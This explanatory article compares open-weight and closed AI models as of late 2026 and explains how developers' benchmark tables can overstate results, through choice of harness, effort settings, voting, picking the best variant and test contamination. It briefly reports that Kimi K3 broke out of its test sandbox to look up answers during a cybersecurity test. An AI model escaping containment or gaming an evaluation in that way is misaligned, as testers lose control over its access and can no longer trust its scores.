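# How far behind the frontier open-weight AI models are, what their releases change, and what developers' own benchmark scores can establish

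## Open weights, frontier labs and benchmark scores

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People can use a closed model only through its developer's products or programming interface (API). As of December 2026, the most capable publicly available models are closed and come from American companies. The most capable open-weight model comes from a Chinese company and is some months behind them.

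Estimates of how many months open-weight models lag behind the frontier depend on who measures the gap and what they measure. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists three of its findings. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and in October 2026 it found a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills alone. Such estimates start from benchmark scores, and developers themselves produce many of the scores in circulation, so judging the size of the gap also requires deciding which scores to believe.

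### What a developer publishes and what it keeps

The models are large neural networks that write text and computer code. A network turns an input into an output through arithmetic, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in that arithmetic. Training sets the weights, which takes a great deal of computing, and afterwards they hold what the model has learned. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) quotes a model card that gives 816 billion parameters for Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026. Anyone with a copy of the weights and sufficient hardware can run the model on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change its behaviour.

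An open-weight release provides much less than an open-source one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, divide a model into training data, code and weights, and point out that many "open" releases contain only the weights. Outsiders can then use and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch, and licences can add further limits, such as restrictions on commercial use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition of open-source AI that requires developers to describe their training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included this description. Without the training data, nobody outside the company can look up whether it contained a benchmark's test questions.

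A model may also be called open-weight because its developer has promised to release the weights. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised in the launch post on its Kimi site to release the weights by 4 November. In the meantime, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, labelled it "Proprietary model". TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) then reported that the weights were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. During those twelve days, how good the best open-weight model was depended on whether Kimi K3.1 Pro counted as one. In a new version of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, the best models with weights already out scored 32, and the leading closed model scored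 58.

### What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. FrontierCode 2.0, a typical recent benchmark from the company Cognition, has 132 programming tasks taken from open-source projects. The grade depends on whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and an attempt that fails any essential check gets zero. An index combines several benchmarks into one number. The October version of the Intelligence Index combines nine, and gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions.

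On tasks like these, a model works as an agent, running commands, reading the output and trying again. The software that lets it do this is called the harness: the prompts, the tools, the number of retries and the limit on tokens (the word-pieces in which models read and write). The same weights can score differently with a different harness. Three organisations have published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Moonshot reported 65.7%, Amazon (2026) reported 63.3% in the announcement of its own model, Ergo, and Artificial Analysis reported 67%.

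The three scores span less than four points, with Moonshot's own in the middle, and some of the difference may be chance variation between runs. It is still enough to change the order at the top. In Moonshot's figures, Kimi is just behind Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, at 66.4%, but in the independent run it scores higher than every other model tested.

Effort settings change scores much more. Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and most let the user choose how much. According to Artificial Analysis, Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum, and the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. That 23-point range is nearly twice the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and Kimi K3.1 Pro. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scores 11 points *below* Kimi. A table that compares two models without giving their effort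 settings therefore omits a factor that can change scores by more than the gap between the models.

The questions in a public benchmark can end up in training data, accidentally or deliberately, because anyone can read them. A held-out benchmark keeps its questions unpublished to prevent this. Amazon's announcement includes both kinds. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On AI SWE, a held-out set that Amazon drew from work in its own businesses, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6.

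Familiarity with the questions may not explain Kimi's public score. The public and held-out tests contain different work, and Amazon chose the held-out tasks while launching a competitor to Kimi. The previous model, Kimi K3, is also a clear counterexample, because it did well on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work such as spreadsheets and presentations. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it came second of all models in July with a rating of 1543, against 1574 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1501 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

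The Intelligence Index raises the same puzzle. In the October version, private test sets or held-out answers account for 60% of the weight for the first time, and the gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12. Secrecy may explain part of that increase, but one of the two tests with the widest gaps is Terminal-Bench-Science, which Amazon lists as a public benchmark. That test is very hard, and most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tried scored under 10%. The new index differs from the old one in difficulty, subject and privacy, and the overall scores don't separate their effects.

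### The leading models in December 2026

Because each new version of the Intelligence Index changes the tests, Artificial Analysis also keeps a Progress Index, a continuous scale for comparing models over time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used it to compare open-weight and closed models on 3 December. Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model that Anthropic released on 9 November, had the highest score overall, 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337. Amazon Ergo, released two days before the comparison, led the American open-weight models with 323.

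Fable 5.2 also leads the current Intelligence Index with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The scores for the labs just behind Anthropic date from late October, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the same index, one point below Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index gave a similar order that month. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first, and that Gemini 4 Argon was level with the older Claude Fable 5.1.

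These rankings and the term "frontier" here cover only models that the public can use. Labs also have models that the public can't use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached a given score privately some time before anyone outside could measure it.

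Among open-weight models, Kimi leads Ergo fairly consistently. Amazon's own table shows Kimi ahead on eight of nine public benchmarks and Ergo ahead on all three of Amazon's internal ones. Other strong Chinese releases include Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Among American open-weight models, Ergo took the lead from Muse Spark Open, which had held it for less than two months.

The five releases in the table roughly trace how the field developed. The last column gives Raschka's count of the days between the first closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

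| Released | Model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 |
| 1 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

The lags in that column show no steady trend, and five hand-picked models would be weak evidence for one. Ergo's 175 days reflect Amazon's position, not that of open-weight models in general, since anyone could download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro a month earlier. The lag in days also doesn't reflect a change in what the models are useful for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that DeepSeek-R1 caused a great stir but that no one used it for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many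 of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. "No one" is surely too strong, but being three months behind a capable software agent is commercially different from being three months behind a chatbot.

### Three gaps

People who ask whether "the gap" is closing may have any of three comparisons in mind.

One comparison is between the best closed model and the best open-weight model. As of December 2026, these are Fable 5.2, which scores 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337.

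Another is between the leading labs and all other developers, whether or not they release their models' weights. A company can trail Anthropic and OpenAI with a closed model or an open-weight one, and can catch up without publishing anything.

The last comparison is between American and Chinese developers, and the result depends on which models are counted. Across all models, the best American one is Fable 5.2 and the best Chinese one appears to be Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted on launch day that only Opus 5.5 scored higher on the index then in use, so no closed Chinese model did. The closed–open and American–Chinese comparisons therefore currently involve the same two models, which is probably why so many people treat them as one. Among open-weight models alone, the best Chinese model is ahead of the best American one by about three months on Raschka's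 measure.

Two Meta releases within a single week in October affected these comparisons differently. The first was Muse Wonder, a closed model that Lambert judged to be behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and similar to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Meta did less well on the new Intelligence Index ten days later, where none of its models scored above 50. Muse Wonder brought one more developer close to the leading labs, but it gave people who download models nothing new. A few days after Muse Wonder, Meta released Muse Spark Open, with weights. Lambert estimated that it helped cut the gap between the best American and the best Chinese open models roughly in half. But it was weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which were already out, so the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model did not change.

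### Who needs to know

Companies that download a model can run it on their own hardware and customise it with their own data, but they want to know how much capability they give up by doing so. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes firms that install such systems for clients looking at open-weight models as a way to control costs. The model's country of origin can also matter. Amazon's cloud division said its customers had asked in particular for an open-weight model from an American provider, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026). For those customers, Ergo's 175-day gap matters more than Kimi's 64-day gap.

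Governments have a different problem because nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. Licence terms don't help much. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 Washington considered banning open weights and decided against it.

People who defend computer systems treat the lag as warning time. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request or cut off a customer, but a user of an open-weight model can train the safeguards away. If the best open-weight model is about half a year behind closed models, roughly the figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), defenders have had about that long to prepare for attackers with no such restrictions. Moonshot evidently sees the concern, since it says it cut hacking data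 before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Finally, the leading labs' profit margins are at stake. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that if open models stay close enough to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, models will become a commodity and nobody will earn much from selling them.

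## Reading a developer's own benchmark table

Much of the first evidence about how close a new model is to the frontier comes from a table that its developer made. The scores are usually real results, but the developer chose the benchmarks, the harness, the effort setting, the number of attempts per question, the source of the rivals' scores and the version of the model to test. Any of those choices can add several points. A few words near the table, such as "in its class" or "experimental version", often reveal the choice.

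### Benchmarks in the table and benchmarks left out

A developer that runs thirty benchmarks and publishes the ten best can make an uneven model look strong without altering any scores. Amazon, for example, published Ergo's results on both its internal tests and public benchmarks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was mostly ahead on the public ones. If Amazon had published only the internal tests, Ergo would have looked better than Kimi in every area.

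Omissions are easiest to spot when a release advertises a particular ability. In April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout and promoted its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 10 million tokens. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) mentions two kinds of supporting result, retrieving a "needle" (a short passage hidden in a very long text) and predicting tokens well across 10 million tokens of code. A model can find a needle and still be unable to reason about a long document. Lambert's *Llama 4*, published by Interconnects, treats the needle test as necessary but not sufficient, and names RULER and NoLiMa as more modern tests.

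The choice of comparison models matters too. Meta described Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model it had not released, as state of the art "for non-reasoning models" on maths and some other tests. That phrase excludes OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which were both already out. A claim that a model is "best in its class" is limited in the same way, because the developer decides which models the class includes.

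### Harness, tools and grading

Tools and extra agents can change a score more than a new generation of model does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% in a version that runs several agents in parallel, according to Scientific American. The words to look for are "with tools", "with Python", "parallel agents" and "internal scaffold" (a scaffold is the same as a harness).

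A tool can also change what the test measures. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* objects to the Python scores that xAI published for the AIME and HMMT, two high-school competitions that contestants take by hand. One AIME problem asks how many triples of whole numbers up to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. Without a computer, this takes some number theory, and no model had solved it at the time. With Python, a short script can check all 387 million triples.

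Scores also depend on who grades the answers, especially when the answers are proofs. xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the version with several agents, scored 62% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, as graded by xAI's own staff. Epoch AI points out that internal graders may give partial credit more generously than others would. It prefers outside graders who follow a fixed rubric and don't know which model wrote which proof, as at the testing project MathArena. No company met that standard. xAI paid for the report in which Epoch AI called some of xAI's charts misleading, though Epoch AI kept editorial control.

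An outside test can understate a model's ability. When MathArena tried Grok 4 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, many of its responses gave only a final answer with no proof, and it scored 12%. xAI then suggested a short prompt that it had used in training, and the score rose to 21%. A developer's figures can legitimately be higher than other people's because it knows how to get the best results from its own model, but buyers who don't know the prompt will get the lower performance.

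### Reasoning effort: o3 on FrontierMath

Changing only the effort setting moved Claude Opus 5.5's score on the Intelligence Index by 23 points. A release may call this setting "high", "max", "extended thinking" or "test-time compute" (the computing a model uses while it answers). If the release doesn't mention effort, it is safest to assume that the scores come from the highest setting.

The best-known dispute over effort concerns OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished maths problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when rival models solved around 2%. The public got access to o3 four months later, and Epoch AI ran the test itself and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports.

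Chance can't explain a difference that large, so something about the test or the model must have been different. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems has a standard error of 3.2 points, and a score of 10% on 290 has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the 15-point gap is about four times the combined standard error.

The difference probably has more than one cause. Epoch AI suggested that it could come from a stronger harness, more computing per question or the different set of problems. The model had also changed. OpenAI's December result came from a prerelease version, and Gülen (2025) reports that the public o3 was tuned for chat and product use. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, whose author was disappointed by the smaller o3-mini in ordinary use, adds that OpenAI seems to give its models tools, more time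 and, in some experiments, more than one try.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the launch that the 25% score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". According to Gülen, OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's 10%. The announcement was therefore accurate, and a careful reader could have found both numbers, but most people remembered 25%. The model customers got in April scored 10%.

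OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can see both the problems and the solutions. The exception is a set of 50 for which OpenAI would get only the problems, and Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it wrote. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It received permission ahead of the o3 announcement and made the partnership public, but didn't explain then who owned the problems or could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open with them.

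Access to the answers could have raised both scores, but it doesn't by itself explain the drop from 25% to 10%, because OpenAI had access to most of the problems behind both. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said at the time that he personally believed OpenAI had not trained on the problems, but that Epoch AI had yet to verify the result. The possibility of inflated scores is reason enough to check who funded a benchmark and who holds the answers.

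### Attempts per question: Grok 3's voting scores

The simplest way to score a model is to let it answer each question once, which developers write as pass@1. Another way is voting. With cons@64 ("consensus at 64"), the model answers each question 64 times and its most common answer is scored.

Voting helps when a model's mistakes are scattered. Suppose a model gets a question right on 40% of its tries and spreads the other 60% over many wrong answers. A single attempt scores 0.4 of a point on average. Over 64 attempts, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common one, so voting scores the full point. Voting scores zero, however, if one wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

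A looser rule, pass@k, gives credit if any of k attempts is right. With 64 attempts per question, a model that has a 5% chance of being right on each attempt gets credit for 96% of the questions. This makes some sense for software, where a user can run the program and see which attempt works. For most other questions, the user would have to know the answer already to pick out the right attempt.

In February 2025 xAI launched Grok 3 with charts comparing it with OpenAI's models. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that it scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, an exam released only a week earlier, which limited the chance that the model had trained on the questions. The post attributes the score to the "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", which means that the model answered each question 64 times and its most common answer was graded. The next sentence of the post gives scores on two other benchmarks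 without making clear whether they also used this voting method.

xAI had published both voting and single-attempt scores, and Data Phoenix compared the two. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high effort setting, had only a single-attempt score.

| Model | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82.0 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6 | none given |

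o3-mini scores higher than both Grok models when each model gets one attempt, but lower than both when Grok's answers are chosen by voting across 64 attempts and o3-mini still gets one. Voting also reverses the order of xAI's two Grok models, because it adds 16 points to the larger one's score and about 9 to the smaller one's. It requires 64 times as many answers, so few customers would pay for it on everyday questions.

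Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI was only doing what OpenAI had done. Data Phoenix doesn't find this quite accurate. OpenAI had published voting scores for an older model, o1, to show that the new o3-mini could beat it with a single attempt, whereas xAI gave the extra attempts to the model it was promoting. xAI had a respectable case without voting, since *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini (high) on the previous year's AIME, on the science test GPQA and on the coding test LiveCodeBench.

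More recent releases can be clearer about this. Microsoft AI's June report on the model MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) labels its curves for AIME 2025 and a hard part of LiveCodeBench as pass@1, averaged over several runs. Readers can therefore tell how attempts were counted, which people argued about with the Grok 3 charts.

### Where the rivals' scores come from

A developer can get its rivals' scores by running their models itself, by copying figures that they published, or by using an independent tester's results. Each method can bias the comparison. A developer that runs a rival's model has little reason to look for the prompt that works best for that model. Copied figures come from a different harness, and sometimes from a different number of attempts, as with o3-mini in the Grok 3 charts. An independent tester may have run the rival's model at a lower effort setting.

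Footnotes sometimes give the source of a score. Empty cells can also suggest that a developer copied published scores, since one that runs every model itself can usually fill them. xAI's table for Grok 3 without reasoning covers six models on eight benchmarks, and five of its 48 cells are empty. A few of the gaps may be there because some models can't process images or video, but others suggest that xAI looked for a published figure and didn't find one. Two developers' scores for the same model can be close. Amazon's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 2.4 points below Moonshot's own.

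Third-party databases and charts that look independent can also include scores reported by developers. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 benchmarks, lists who produced each set of scores. For six benchmarks, a single independent evaluator ran every model in the same way. For four, the scores came largely from developers or outside submissions, or weren't comparable for some other reason, and the remaining seven had partial problems. About 70% of the figures for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, came from developers' technical reports, and the number of worked examples in the prompt varied between them. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 compiled the list and the human authors edited it only lightly, so individual entries may be wrong, but the general pattern is believable.

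### The tested model and the released one: Llama 4 Maverick

A developer can also report results from a different model than the one it releases, as Meta did for its headline result in April 2025. The result came from Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

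Meta reported an LMArena rating of 1417 for Maverick and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". The downloadable weights were for a different version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena identified the tested model as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, said it was customised to appeal to human voters, and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers. According to The Decoder (2025), these showed that the experimental model wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons.

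LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautions that neighbouring models often differ only marginally, so a rank can exaggerate a gap. Still, the downloadable version did not lead on other tests either. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at its release.

Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports this reply and describes it as somewhat evasive. It also notes that the Arena did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". But Meta did not state on the label that the result didn't apply to the model people could download.

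In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His departure and his criticism of the company are reasons for some caution, but his account matches Meta's own wording at least for the Arena. If the practice extended to other benchmarks, the launch table described a combination of models that nobody could download or buy.

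### Private variants on the Arena

Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants in a single month before the launch, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten, and academic labs none. The researchers found this by collecting samples of Arena votes and identifying the anonymous models in them. The Arena published a rating only for the model a company released, so the company could pick its best variant without revealing how the others scored.

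Picking the best variant inflates the rating even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus some luck, and the highest of several tends to have the most luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this on the Arena by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different late-stage versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

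LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that large companies test more because they build more. The two ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive after the release.

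LMArena has a point about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena adds that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. The real experiment allows a rough check. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. That corresponds to winning 53% of votes against an equally good model, which is enough to pass several neighbours but far too little to turn a mediocre model into a leader.

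The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Several worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena, and they disclosed this.

New votes correct a rating that was high by luck, but not one that was high because the company tailored the model to Arena's voters. If a company tests 27 variants that really differ and keeps the one whose style those voters like best, its rating will stay high however many new votes come in. LMArena regards helping companies find their best model in this way as part of its job. That defence is fair when the company releases the variant it picked, but Meta didn't. Willison also objects that companies that can withdraw their weaker variants have a strong incentive to game the leaderboard, and that the public loses useful information about how well each company is doing. As a modest remedy, LMArena promised that if a company tests more than ten variants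 in parallel, the released model's rating will be labelled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in.

### How much of a lead is luck

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary benchmarks. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 75% on 500 tasks, this is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the score is 75% plus or minus about 4 points.

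The difference between two such scores includes the noise in both, so its standard error is 1.9 × √2, or 2.7 points. Two equally good models would finish at least 2 points apart nearly half the time, so a 2-point lead doesn't show which model is better. A lead of about 5.4 points would meet the usual 95% standard. In Moonshot's own figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 0.7 points, which would be within ordinary noise even on a benchmark of 5,000 tasks. Scores on small tests are much noisier. The AIME has 30 questions a year, each worth 3.3 points, so Grok 3's lead over o3-mini, 93.3% to 86.6%, amounts to only two questions.

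These calculations treat the two scores as independent, which slightly overstates the uncertainty when both models do the same tasks. The uncertainty then depends on how many tasks only one of the models solved. Suppose one model solves 385 of 500 tasks and another solves 375. If the first solved 35 tasks that the second missed, and the second solved 25 that the first missed, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points and the 2-point lead still means little. If those counts were 15 and 5, the standard error is 0.9 points and the lead is probably real. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from total scores alone, which is a good reason for developers to publish results task by task.

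Choosing the best of several variants biases the reported score upward, in addition to the noise. The next table shows the average gain from luck alone when all the variants have a true score of 75% on 500 tasks and the developer reports the highest result.

| Variants tested | Average gain from reporting the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points |
| 27 | 3.9 points |
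| 50 | 4.4 points |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. Ten variants are enough to gain 3 points, which is more than many of the leads developers advertise.

Real gains are probably somewhat smaller, because the calculation assumes that every task is equally uncertain. In practice, a model solves some tasks every time and others never. Suppose it always solves 60% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and has an even chance of solving each of the rest. Its average is still 75%, but luck affects only the remaining 30% of tasks, so the best of ten variants gains about 1.9 points.

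How much a developer gains by picking variants also depends on whether it picks one for the whole table or picks separately for each benchmark, as LeCun described. With eight benchmarks of 500 tasks each and ten equally good variants, a developer that picks the variant with the highest average gains about 1 point on that average, because good and bad luck partly cancel across the benchmarks. If it instead picks the highest-scoring variant for each benchmark, it gains the full 3 points on each of the eight.

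Running each question several times and averaging the results, as Microsoft did, reduces the luck in a single run but not the luck in which questions are on the test. Luck may also play a part in which high scores get noticed. *How far behind are open models?* calls this a winner's curse, because the first model to pass a given score tends to be one with a lucky result. A developer's claim to have released the first model above some round number may therefore rest partly on luck.

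### What a developer's table does establish

A table shows that some configuration of some version of the model reached the score at least once. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call such a result an existence proof and accept that even a closed model can provide one. An existence proof can be important. For example, OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath in December 2024 showed that the company had an internal system far ahead of anything on the market, regardless of what customers received in April 2025.

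Tables are also fairly good for comparing a developer's own successive models, provided that the benchmarks, harness, effort and number of attempts stay the same. If a generous harness adds 5 points to both the old model and the new one, the difference between them doesn't change. The curves from Microsoft AI allow this kind of comparison because they follow one model through training under a fixed scoring rule. The improvement along such a curve is more trustworthy than the absolute scores. But a developer may have adapted the harness to the new model, and the new model may have had more exposure to the test questions, which calls for a separate check.

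When a model's weights are open, other people can test the scores in its developer's table. Michaelov and colleagues explain that closed models are harder to check because their developers can update them without notice, add hidden instructions and filters, and eventually withdraw them. In one comparison the paper cites, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Downloaded weights don't change, but testers still have to record the software, the hardware and any compression of the weights, because these can affect the results. A dated copy of the weights is also useful in case the developer replaces the files.

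This is how government testers could compare their own results with the claims of DeepSeek and Z.ai, and how LMArena could add the downloadable Maverick to its leaderboard within days of the launch. Outsiders could not reproduce the rating of 1417, because Meta had not released the weights of the version that received it. Nobody outside OpenAI could independently run the December version of o3, and the model released to the public as o3 in April was a different one.

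## Checking whether the model has seen the test

Rerunning a benchmark on downloaded weights can't show whether the model's training data included the questions. If the model memorised the answers, it will score just as well for an independent tester as it did for its developer. Testers can use other checks to look for signs of memorisation, such as the model completing a question when given only the first half.

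Three things can raise a score without a matching rise in ability. The training data may contain the test questions or answers (contamination). The developer may train the model on close imitations of the benchmark's tasks. Or the model may find the answers during the test. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did this in a cybersecurity test. Testers can prevent most lookups by cutting off internet access. Epoch AI notes that the coding benchmark DeepSWE does this.

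Developers are allowed to train on imitations of benchmark tasks. A developer that wants its model to fix bugs has to train it on bugs, and no rule sets how different they must be from those in a popular benchmark. Cloutier and colleagues write that developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks this way. *How far behind are open models?* points out that this can also happen unintentionally, because developers like to train on tasks that a program can grade, and those are also the easiest tasks to turn into a benchmark.

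Imitation, in which a model trains on questions that resemble the benchmark's, is harder to detect than contamination or lookup. The model never saw the actual questions, so it can't recite them. Testing it on new questions in the same style doesn't reveal the imitation either, because the training helps with those too. Part of the gain is real skill, and the score is misleading only as a guide to work that looks different from the benchmark.

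Some signs that a model has seen a test are indirect. The biology software company LatchBio ran Kimi K3 on its own biology benchmarks and found it about level with Claude Opus 4.6, although Kimi K3's coding scores matched those of much newer models. But a model can be better at coding than at biology for ordinary reasons. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* also reports that the model kept mentioning a "grader" in its reasoning, even in tasks that had none. This suggests a lot of training on graded tasks, but doesn't show which tasks.

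### Getting a model to recite the test

One way to look for contamination is to give a model the start of a test question and ask it to continue. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tried this on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba that was known for high maths scores. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and counted how often it wrote the remaining 40% word for word. They mainly used MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems.

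One of these problems asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. A Qwen2.5 model was given only the opening words, which don't mention 2²⁴. It wrote out the rest of the question and then gave the correct answer, 7. Given the same words, Meta's Llama 3.1 made up a different question, about divisors.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed word for word | Llama 3.1 8B, completed word for word |
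|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |

Skill at maths can't explain the top row, because a model can't use it to work out how a question ends. The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. It completed none of the questions from AIME 2025 and the May 2025 LiveMathBench, which were too new to have been in its training data. Although Minerva Math dates from 2022, the model had barely memorised it. A benchmark's age and fame are therefore poor guides to whether a particular model has memorised it.

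The finding also changed how researchers interpreted some earlier experiments in reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good answers. Several teams had found that even random rewards improved Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, and only correct rewards produced steady gains. In the earlier experiments, random rewards had apparently helped Qwen2.5 retrieve answers it already had.

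The new problems tested long calculations rather than competition maths, and their reward gave partial credit for near misses, so they were not a close match for the old ones. The word-for-word completions are stronger evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen the test. Qwen2.5 also gained more than Llama from correct rewards on the new problems, so it probably had seen the test and was also better at maths.

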